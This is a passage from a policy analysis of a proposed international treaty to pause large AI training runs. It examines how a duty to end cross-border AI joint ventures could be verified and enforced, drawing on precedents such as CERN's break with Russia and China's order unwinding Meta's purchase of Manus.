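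One of Kim's cases shows why a joint paper published after an order may not be a breach. In 2017 two North Koreans, a professor at a Chinese university and a researcher at the University of Detroit Mercy published a method for controlling electric motors with a neural network. The UN's order on scientific cooperation with North Korea dated from November 2016. Because the same four people had published on the subject in 2016 and had acknowledged some of the same grants, Kim concluded that the work might have begun, and perhaps finished, before the order. He inferred this with the help of the grant numbers, which a count of papers would have left out.

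In a second case, a scholar at George Mason University's campus in South Korea and two at Pyongyang University of Science and Technology published a paper in 2019 on software that reads printed Chinese characters. They planned to work next on verifying signatures. Kim found no later paper. The scholars may have stopped or continued without publishing.

### Why a joint paper is weak evidence of a joint venture

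Much collaboration never leads to a paper. *International Collaboration in Science* (2013) calls co-authorship the most formal sign of collaboration, but says a joint paper is only one of several possible results. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, and partners in a prohibited run would have a much stronger reason for secrecy. A search of publications is therefore likely to miss the ventures that a termination duty is meant to end.

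They also turn up many partnerships that the duty does not cover. In WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, says that students and their advisers often keep working together long after the student has left. If the student returns to their home country, the pair's next paper is international, even though they share no budget and may be using a single rented server.

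Frequent co-authorship does not prove that a joint venture exists either. Between 2010 and 2019, Chinese universities took part in all five of the most frequent international AI collaborations, four of them with Microsoft in the United States, according to *Understanding Team Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence from the perspective of Geographic Distance* (2020). Ranking partners by their number of papers would therefore put Microsoft near the top. But the papers might come from a shared laboratory, or from internships and visiting posts that gave the universities no say in which models Microsoft trained.

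The publication record can also change for reasons unrelated to the research. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions and trade restrictions. The foundation reversed the decision after four days. If the rule had stayed, some joint papers would have disappeared from the conference even though the joint work continued. Researchers who know that inspectors read author lists can also hide a collaboration by leaving a name off.

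Publications still help officials choose whom to ask. A paper lists the researchers' names and employers, often identifies a funder, and may describe the model and the training run. Officials should then request the contract and the computing records, which are much better evidence of shared control.

### Cloud records

A cloud company knows who pays for its chips, which chips the customer used and for how long. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The company would almost certainly notice a customer that size. But a customer running an existing model for the public could have a similar bill, so the company would also need some information about the workload. A customer could also split the run evenly among ten providers, each of which would see only a tenth of it.

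A joint venture's cloud account may be in the name of a shell company or of one partner that pays for everyone. Login records are more useful, because they can show engineers in several countries working on the same project. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large models. A pause treaty could require the same of providers in every State Party, along with a list of everyone with access to the project.

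### Finding the chips and checking their use

Barnett and Abeyta describe how states would find undeclared chips, using methods that depend on the size of the cluster. Data centres with 10,000 or more H100s are visible in satellite images, give off a lot of heat and need heavy electrical connections. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. For smaller clusters, governments would rely more on sales records, inspections, undercover purchases and informants. Below about 100 chips, the search "may start to become quite difficult".

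Sales records have gaps as well. Barnett and Abeyta think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for a hundred unrecorded clusters of a thousand chips each.

Under their timetable, states are expected to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters, with about 16 chips, would take until the second year. This conflicts with the draft's text, which gives members 120 days to find every cluster. The delay matters less than it seems, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even at the rate Barnett and Abeyta assume, which is faster than the 40% used here. Partners who linked several small clusters could reach that total sooner, unless inspectors discovered the link.

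Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine what the chips are being used for. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so the agency could allow only slow cables in data centres that serve existing models. It could also measure power, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and have operators declare their workloads. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared workload to check whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

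The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments probably would not sign without this exception, but it is a problem for a duty to end joint ventures. If two defence ministries ran a joint laboratory, they would presumably put it at such a site, where foreign inspectors see least.

All these methods help the agency make the first finding. The agency could use them to learn that a cluster in State B was training a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but not which other States Parties had to order a company or university to leave the joint venture.

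### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a project usually know what it is training and who the partners are. Barnett and Abeyta estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview a large part of that group every year, but not of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

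The draft lets the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The agency could also track where those researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Employment records would help identify joint projects, since a group of engineers leaving a university in State A for the same small company in State B may be a sign of one.

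The researcher's home state may send an observer to the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, which could undermine them. If that state is a partner in a hidden venture, the researcher would have to describe the venture in front of an official from the government hiding it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety, which seems much better.

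Whistleblowers come forward by choice, so nobody can count on them, but they may report things that inspectors didn't think to ask about. Barnett and Abeyta's draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. It makes secrecy agreements unenforceable against them, provides anonymous ways to report, and obliges members to offer asylum. It does not offer money, which Barnett and Abeyta note some would see as a reward for betraying one's country. The protection is weakest for an engineer in a non-member state, which has not promised not to retaliate against her, so asylum in a member state may be the only provision that helps her.

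### How ready the methods are

Research on verifying AI agreements suggests that the methods that rely on people could start first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. Like the draft, the paper comes from MIRI, so it is not an independent check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a government that defeated one would still face the others. Much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Barnett and Abeyta similarly expect the best on-chip controls to take two to five years, and would put inspectors in the data centres until then.

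*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers two problems that joint projects make worse. Partners may repeat the same calculations on different machines, so inspectors need rules for counting duplicated operations. And a government may try to silence its own whistleblowers, which is most likely when it is a partner in the project.

The methods that would be ready soonest are therefore also the best at showing who shares a project. A termination duty could rely on them early, before the better hardware needed for the general training limit is available. But testimony is uneven, because few people in some countries would dare to speak, and a rival or dismissed employee could make a false report with little effort or risk.

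### How many alarms would be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that States Parties know of 10,000 international AI collaborations and that the duty covers 50 of them. Officials screen all 10,000 by computer, using registers, grant records and publications. The screen flags 90% of the covered collaborations and 5% of the others.

The screen flags 45 of the 50 covered collaborations and misses five. It also flags about 498 (5%) of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 543 flagged collaborations, or roughly 8%, are covered. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are 199 harmless collaborations for every covered one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

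Inspectors could not visit all 543. Barnett and Abeyta's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so the visits would take 27 years if all were in the same country. Each inspection also needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could refuse one on its own territory.

A second check would shorten the list. If officials compared the 543 cases with chip and cloud records, and this check had the same error rates as the first, it would keep about 40 of the 45 covered collaborations and about 25 of the 498 others. Around 62% of the remaining cases would then be covered collaborations, and inspectors in several countries could visit them all within a year. But the two checks together would miss nine or ten of the 50 covered collaborations, instead of five.

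This works only if the errors in the two checks are unrelated. Partners who hide their shares behind a nominee may well also rent chips under a false name, and both checks would then miss the same ventures.

In practice, officials would not know that 50 collaborations were covered. If 500 were, the first screen alone would flag 450 of them and 475 others, so almost half of the flagged collaborations would be covered. The agency could estimate the true number by fully investigating a random sample, including some collaborations the screen had cleared. Such a sample is also the only good way to learn what the screen misses.

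A flag should therefore lead first to a written request for the contract, the budget and the computing records. If the answers were poor, interviews could follow, with a challenge inspection as the last step. The host state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. That is too little time to remove a large cluster unnoticed, especially as officials may search vehicles leaving the site, but enough time to copy the weights or shred a contract. Inspectors trying to identify the partners should therefore secure the documents before they announce the visit.

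### Trade secrets and privacy

Because of false alarms, 498 harmless collaborations in the invented example would have to show officials their contracts, and perhaps their code and data.

Besides barring inspectors from taking data away, Barnett and Abeyta's draft requires the agency to log access to sensitive data and treats a leak of a whistleblower's identity as a breach of the treaty. But the agency must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A joint British-Indian laboratory that declared its training plans would be giving them to the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. It could reasonably fear that one of those competitors would eventually see the plans, whatever the treaty said about confidentiality.

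The agency needs far less than this to enforce a termination duty. It must know who the partners are, how much computation they plan to use and who makes the decisions, but it seldom needs the training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that an AI system could examine secret material and report only a result that is safe to share, such as whether a run used an approved method. The paper rates this as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Until then, a small team could read the documents on site and send the two governments a summary, though both may distrust a summary they cannot check.

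Individual researchers have less power than companies to object to monitoring. The version of the draft published by If Anyone Builds It would monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", while Barnett and Abeyta's text would monitor only employment status. Tracking the whereabouts of thousands of scientists would reveal which doctors, churches and political meetings they visit, and some governments would welcome an excuse to collect that information. Employment records and interviews would give the agency most of what it needs.

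Being investigated can harm researchers even if the case is later dropped. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding links to China in a grant application. They dropped the charges a year later, after learning that the funder had not required him to disclose those links. A screen that flags hundreds of harmless collaborations could do similar but milder harm to many researchers, and those with family or former colleagues abroad would be most likely to be flagged. The treaty should bar states from treating a flag as evidence of wrongdoing and require them to tell people when they have been cleared and delete the files.

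## Ended research partnerships and the problem of enforcement

Governments that find a prohibited joint venture still have to end it. No government has yet had to do this under a pause treaty, but governments and universities have ended or narrowed several international research partnerships since 2022. Most were in physics or engineering, and the partners who left were reacting to a war or to fears about national security. These cases still show where the people, money and knowledge go when one partner leaves.

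### CERN and the scientists who changed employer

CERN took 33 months to end its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its Council, which represents the member states, began with a partial freeze in March and decided on a full halt in June. Russian scientists and engineers who already had CERN passes could keep working until 30 November 2024, but people from Russian and Belarusian institutions could not get new ones, according to Meduza (2024).

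Much of the delay came from the cooperation agreements, which normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ran until 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia until 30 November. The Council voted to let them expire on 15 December 2023, only 12 days before the notice deadline for Belarus. A government that plans to join a pause treaty should check such dates early, because a research agreement may otherwise renew for another five years.

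About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today. In a 2024 AFP report carried by Dawn, a CERN spokesman said that fewer than 500 would have to stop working there, and that about 90 Russians could continue because they had moved to laboratories elsewhere. blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reported that fewer than 350 scientists were still affiliated with Russian institutes the day before the deadline, and that most of them did not live in Geneva.

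The 90 could continue because CERN had ended its relations with institutions, not with individual Russians. This was probably fair to the scientists, but an AI engineer who changes employers raises a different problem. If she leaves a prohibited laboratory for a university in a State Party, the general limit on training still covers her work. But if she moves to a state outside the treaty, she takes her experience of large training runs with her, and that state has no duty to stop her from using it.

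Few democracies would forbid AI engineers to emigrate, so it may be better to compete for them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Members of a pause treaty could do the same for AI engineers. Paying 500 engineers $1 million a year each would cost $500 million a year, about the price of 16,000 H100 chips.

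CERN also kept one large link with Russia, its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, north of Moscow, with 16 member countries. The Council decided not to end the agreement, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, but the limits of March 2022 remain. Under those limits, the two organisations cancelled joint conferences, gave up their observer status with each other and removed each other's scientists from their committees.

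A physicist employed in Dubna can therefore still take part in CERN's experiments, while a colleague at a Moscow university cannot. This is a big exception, since several hundred of the original 1,000 scientists came from JINR. It is also why the termination duty proposed earlier would cover international organisations. Otherwise, a partner excluded as a national institute could return through an international one.

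### Universities that left and partners that carried on

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped to build the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university near Moscow, and in 2019 it approved a five-year extension of the partnership, according to Times Higher Education. MIT's president decided to end the relationship after Russia invaded Ukraine, and MIT (2022) sent notice the next day, 25 February. It could act so quickly because the contract gave it a right to terminate.

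The notice did not by itself stop the joint research. The two institutions had nine three-year projects under way, and each would decide separately whether to keep supporting them, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022). The number of researchers affected is unclear. Skoltech's *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022) acknowledged MIT's contribution over ten years and said that Skoltech would continue with its other partners. MIT could not take back the courses it had designed or what its professors had taught, even though it could withdraw its name and staff. The US government did not sanction Skoltech until August, about five months after MIT had left.

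American universities took much longer to leave joint institutes in China. In 2016 Georgia Tech agreed to set up an institute in Shenzhen with the city government and Tianjin University. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations it considers a security concern. According to WTTL's *Georgia Tech Retreats from China*, Georgia Tech dropped a planned doctoral programme and capped enrolment at 10% of its original target. It did not decide to leave until September 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that about 300 students could still finish their degrees.

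The University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025. US prosecutors had charged five students from the programme in a case about photographs of a military exercise, according to AsAmNews (2025), and the university's president cited national security. The institute had begun in 2006, and the partners had signed a second ten-year agreement in 2018.

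The institute did not close. Shanghai Jiao Tong "upgraded" it to a Global College, according to SJTU Global College's *Milestones*, and the college welcomed new students in September 2025, eight months after Michigan's decision. It signed agreements with the University of Waterloo in Canada in October and the University of Hong Kong in December. In April 2026 it celebrated its twentieth anniversary, counted from its founding with Michigan, and opened a research centre for terahertz communication. Shanghai Jiao Tong also has a new college with Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, and that college expects 5,000 students, according to the Pudong government's *Two new colleges established in Shanghai, enrolling students this year* (2026).

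A duty to end joint ventures would have the same result if the replacement partner came from a state outside the treaty. If the United States had joined a pause treaty and Canada had not, the University of Waterloo could have replaced the University of Michigan in a joint AI laboratory just as easily.

The University of California, Berkeley, went further than ending an agreement. After considering the move for almost a year, it began giving up all its ownership of an institute in Shenzhen that it shared with Tsinghua University, a spokesman told The College Fix. The news site put the Chinese funding at $87.5 million. Like the share sales described earlier, this removes the foreign owner but leaves the institute in Shenzhen.

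The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025) lists these three endings with several others and praises the universities. Congressional pressure almost certainly influenced the universities, but no law required them to leave. These endings are therefore weak evidence of how a university that wanted to stay would respond to a legal duty.

### The narrowed US-China science agreement

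Governments can also keep a partnership and remove the sensitive subjects. The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979, under which their agencies arrange joint research. The two governments let it lapse in August 2024 while they argued over its terms, and on 13 December they signed a protocol renewing it for five years. The US State Department said the new version covered only basic research and would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

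There is no useful count of the people affected, because the agreement is a framework that funds no projects itself. It also never governed private research. An American and a Chinese company could have trained a model together before the change, and the change did not prevent this.

Some basic research also helps developers build larger models. A treaty that exempted basic research would have exempted the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, which researchers at Google developed while working on translation. Barnett and Abeyta cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2.

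### China's order on Manus

Only one recent case involves a government ordering an AI company's private owners to separate. Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human input), came from a Chinese start-up that later moved to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the start-up. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* cites a Reuters figure of about $2 billion for the purchase.

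CGTN (2026) reported that on 27 April 2026 an office of China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to cancel it. The order was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The legal publisher Chambers pointed out that China seemed to have little authority over the deal, since the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller's public-facing company was in Singapore. But the order referred to the Manus "project" and not to any company. The law firm O'Melveny took this as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it.

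The parties complied with China's order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties by 12 June. In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had then bought the company back. On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. The separation took 127 days from the order, a week longer than the Security Council had allowed for closing North Korean ventures.

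It is unclear how many staff were affected. According to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*, some users temporarily lost access and had to back up and restore their data, and the company planned to delete some customer data.

China could not send officials into Meta's offices, so it probably relied on the people and interests it could reach. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reports that China stopped two of the founders from travelling abroad, although both later appeared at a product launch in Singapore. Some of the original investors were Chinese, and Meta earned about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China. A small state without such influence could have issued the same order to no effect.

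The order changed who owned the work but did not reduce it. In October the parent company raised more than $500 million, and earlier press reports had put its valuation at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered. It is also hiring a team to develop products for China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. This presumably suited Beijing, which objected to the foreign owner, not the research. A pause treaty would aim to reduce the research, whoever owned it.

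Meta's engineers also had up to five and a half months to study how Manus worked. Both companies now offer personal agents, Meta's Muse and Manus's Cue. This does not show that either copied the other, because many companies were developing similar products. An inspector would have almost no way to determine what Meta had learned or to make Meta stop using it.

### Responses to a breach

In each of these cases, at least one partner was willing to leave or had a government that could make it leave. A pause treaty also needs a way to deal with a State Party that secretly continues a venture or refuses to close it.

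The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with consultation under Article XI. If that fails, Article XII lists trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The last step is a "Protective Action", which may mean sabotage or force. Barnett and Abeyta describe a similar escalation, from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting the work.

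If a state breaches the termination duty, members can aim asset restrictions and visa bans at the venture itself. They could freeze the joint company's accounts and refuse visas to its directors without harming the rest of the country. Trade sanctions against a large economy also hurt the countries that impose them, and an appeal to the Security Council fails if a permanent member vetoes it. The draft could add milder steps, such as publishing a finding of breach, stopping chip sales to the state, or suspending its vote in the treaty's institutions until its company leaves the venture.

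General treaty law, in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, also lets states suspend a treaty after another member's serious breach, but that response would be a mistake here. For some treaties, such as those on disarmament, one member's breach changes the position of all the others so much that each may suspend its own obligations. Under a pause treaty, members could then respond to one prohibited training run by starting their own. A treaty's own rules on breach override Article 60, so drafters could provide that the offender loses its benefits under the treaty while the other members remain bound by the limits.

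All these measures are slow compared with a training run. The UN had sanctioned North Korea for almost eleven years before it ordered states to close their joint ventures with the country. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about three days on a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, a member may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of certain articles. The target does not have to be a State Party. The measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware or facilities.

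Most breaches of a termination duty would not meet this test. A university that keeps its shares in a foreign laboratory after the deadline has broken the duty, but it is not building superintelligence. Even a joint training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the Strict Threshold, might be meant only to produce a better translation model. Drafters should state this in the treaty, because a state that feared an attack over a late share sale would be unlikely to sign.

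The article sets several safeguards. An action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, except in emergencies, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not take territory or seek to change the government. It must publish a statement that names its targets and says what would make it stop, and it must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. (The article calls the agency AIAI in one place and ISIA elsewhere, which negotiators would need to correct, because the agency helps decide when an attack must end.)

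The safeguards are weaker than they look. The acting state judges the evidence itself, and it may delay its public statement for security reasons. The emergency exception could cover almost every case, because a large cluster can finish a prohibited run before sanctions have any effect. In Barnett and Abeyta's version, the United States and China could also veto Executive Council findings against their own attacks.

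The legal basis is also doubtful. The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who accept action before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, but the draft allows it when only a project is imminent. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq that it believed would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Governments were more divided over strikes on Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, but they have not agreed on a general right to destroy dangerous technology.

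States Parties would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise might help if one member attacked another, though lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force so far in advance. It would not bind states outside the treaty, and members cannot agree among themselves to reduce the protection that the Charter gives those states.

Force might also fail. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 attack on its reactor by expanding its nuclear programme in secret, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the war of 1991. Attackers can destroy chips but not copied weights or the engineers' knowledge. They can also act on false intelligence, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003. No member could bomb a data centre in the United States, China or Russia without risking a nuclear war, so members could in practice enforce the clause only against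 weaker countries.

The argument for a clause permitting force is that sanctions may not stop a government determined to build superintelligence, and one success could threaten everyone. States might also use force regardless of the treaty, so written limits would be better than none. This is a serious argument if one accepts that superintelligence could pose such a threat, but it does not justify using force to enforce a duty to end joint ventures. Members would attack a joint laboratory because of what it was training, and they would have the same reason to attack it if it had only one owner.

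### When secret continuation pays

For most breaches, deterrence depends on whether a state expects the others to find out. Suppose that it gains G by secretly continuing a venture, that discovery costs it F, and that the chance of discovery is p. Suppose also that it loses the gain if the others find out, and that stopping brings neither gain nor loss. On average, continuing pays when

(1 − p)G > pF

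which is the same as p < G / (G + F). With G = 10 and F = 40, in any unit, the break-even chance is 10/50, or 0.2. If p is 0.1, the state can expect to gain 9 and lose 4, so continuing pays. If p is 0.3, it can expect to gain 7 and lose 12, so it does better to stop.

Small changes in the assumptions move the break-even point a good deal:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of discovery |
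|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Members wrongly punish 5% of states that comply | 0.24 |
| The partners keep the gain after discovery | 0.25 |
| Members punish only half of the breaches they discover | 0.33 |
| The gain doubles to 20 | 0.33 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because Skoltech kept what it had learned from MIT, and partners in an AI venture could keep copies of the weights. If members also punished only half of the breaches they discovered, the break-even chance would rise to 0.5.

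Heavier penalties help only if states believe they will be imposed. A penalty of 90 that members impose a third of the time gives a break-even chance of 0.25, so it deters less than a certain penalty of 40. This is another reason not to rely on threats as extreme as military force.

A venture with more staff is also more likely to have someone report it. If a venture has 200 staff and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. With 300 staff it is 26%, which is enough to deter the state in the original example. A joint venture needs people in at least two countries, so it should be harder to hide than a national project of the same size. However, the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely where everyone fears the same police force.

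The formula leaves out several things:

- **Time.** A 10% chance of discovery each year adds up to 27% over three years, but a large training run may take only a month.
- **Different decision-makers.** The government pays for a breach of the treaty, while the company may keep the profits. If the company gains 10 and its government would fine it only 5, it does better to continue unless the chance of discovery is above 0.67. This is a strong reason to require serious penalties in national law.
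- **Mistaken estimates.** Governments don't know p, and officials who want the venture to continue will tend to guess low.
- **The danger itself.** If superintelligence would kill everyone, G is an enormous loss, but a government that did not believe this would calculate as if it were a prize.

It also treats stopping as free, which it may not be if the partner's government continues.

### Who stops first

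Suppose States A and B have both joined the treaty and their companies share a laboratory in B. Each government would like the other to act first. If A's company recalls its engineers first, B's company has the chips and the model to itself. If B disconnects the chips first, A's engineers can take a copy of the weights home and continue training on A's chips.

The formula can include this fear as a loss from stopping. If A expects to lose 10 by falling behind B, continuing is the better choice for A until the chance of discovery reaches (10 + 10)/50, or 0.4, twice the original figure. Inspectors in B would therefore both make it harder for B to cheat and make A less afraid to stop.

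The simplest way to avoid the problem is for both sides to stop at the same time. The treaty could set one date for everyone and place inspectors at the laboratory and both companies' data centres when training ends. If each state's duty began when it ratified, engineers and money would move from the countries that joined early to those that joined late.

If states are to end their joint ventures on a common date, the treaty must specify which of them have to join before it takes effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force because some of them have refused. But if the list were too short, the members would close their ventures while a major AI power carried on. Naming only the few states with the largest chip clusters, and letting them start without the rest, would probably be enough.

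Training has to stop at once, but the partners can divide the rest of the closure into steps. They might hand over a tenth of the chips at a time and check each other before the next step. If one partner cheated at any step, the other would stop cooperating, so the cheater would gain only about a tenth as much. With G = 1 and F = 40, the break-even chance of discovery falls to 1/41, or about 0.02. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly divided the destruction of stockpiles into four stages over ten years.

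Barnett and Abeyta also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. For joint ventures, governments could begin by exchanging lists of the partners and their planned training runs. If a government left a known laboratory off its list, the others would learn not to trust it before the full agreement took effect. But the partners would also have several months' warning to copy the model weights or move their staff, so the treaty should forbid both as soon as governments exchange the lists.

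### The pull of withdrawal

A state that wants to restart a venture can also leave the treaty openly. The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Many arms-control treaties also leave this judgment to the state.

A government would most likely leave such a treaty because it suspected another member of breaking it. The United States left a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. A hidden AI venture could start the same sequence. If members discovered that one government had kept its laboratory running, others might decide that waiting for sanctions to work was too risky.

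A state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before it can lawfully withdraw, and it remains open to Protective Actions after it leaves. These rules make lawful withdrawal unattractive, but a government that wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up the chips it needs. It would do better to cheat, or to announce that it was leaving and keep the chips.

Barnett and Abeyta acknowledge a related weakness. Because their agreement leaves existing chips intact, a country might be able to break it quickly, giving others little time to respond. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Barnett and Abeyta chose the milder approach so that people could keep using today's AI.

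Withdrawal notice periods also need careful drafting. In 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended it one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. A pause treaty should state that the full notice period starts again if a party suspends its notice and later resumes its withdrawal.

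A state's withdrawal from the treaty would not automatically bring back its old joint ventures, because the remaining members' own laws would still bind the partners there. But the departing state's companies could look for new partners in outside states, and two states that left together could combine their laboratories. The treaty should therefore forbid new ventures throughout the notice period, and members should refuse to sell chips to any venture that a former member joins.
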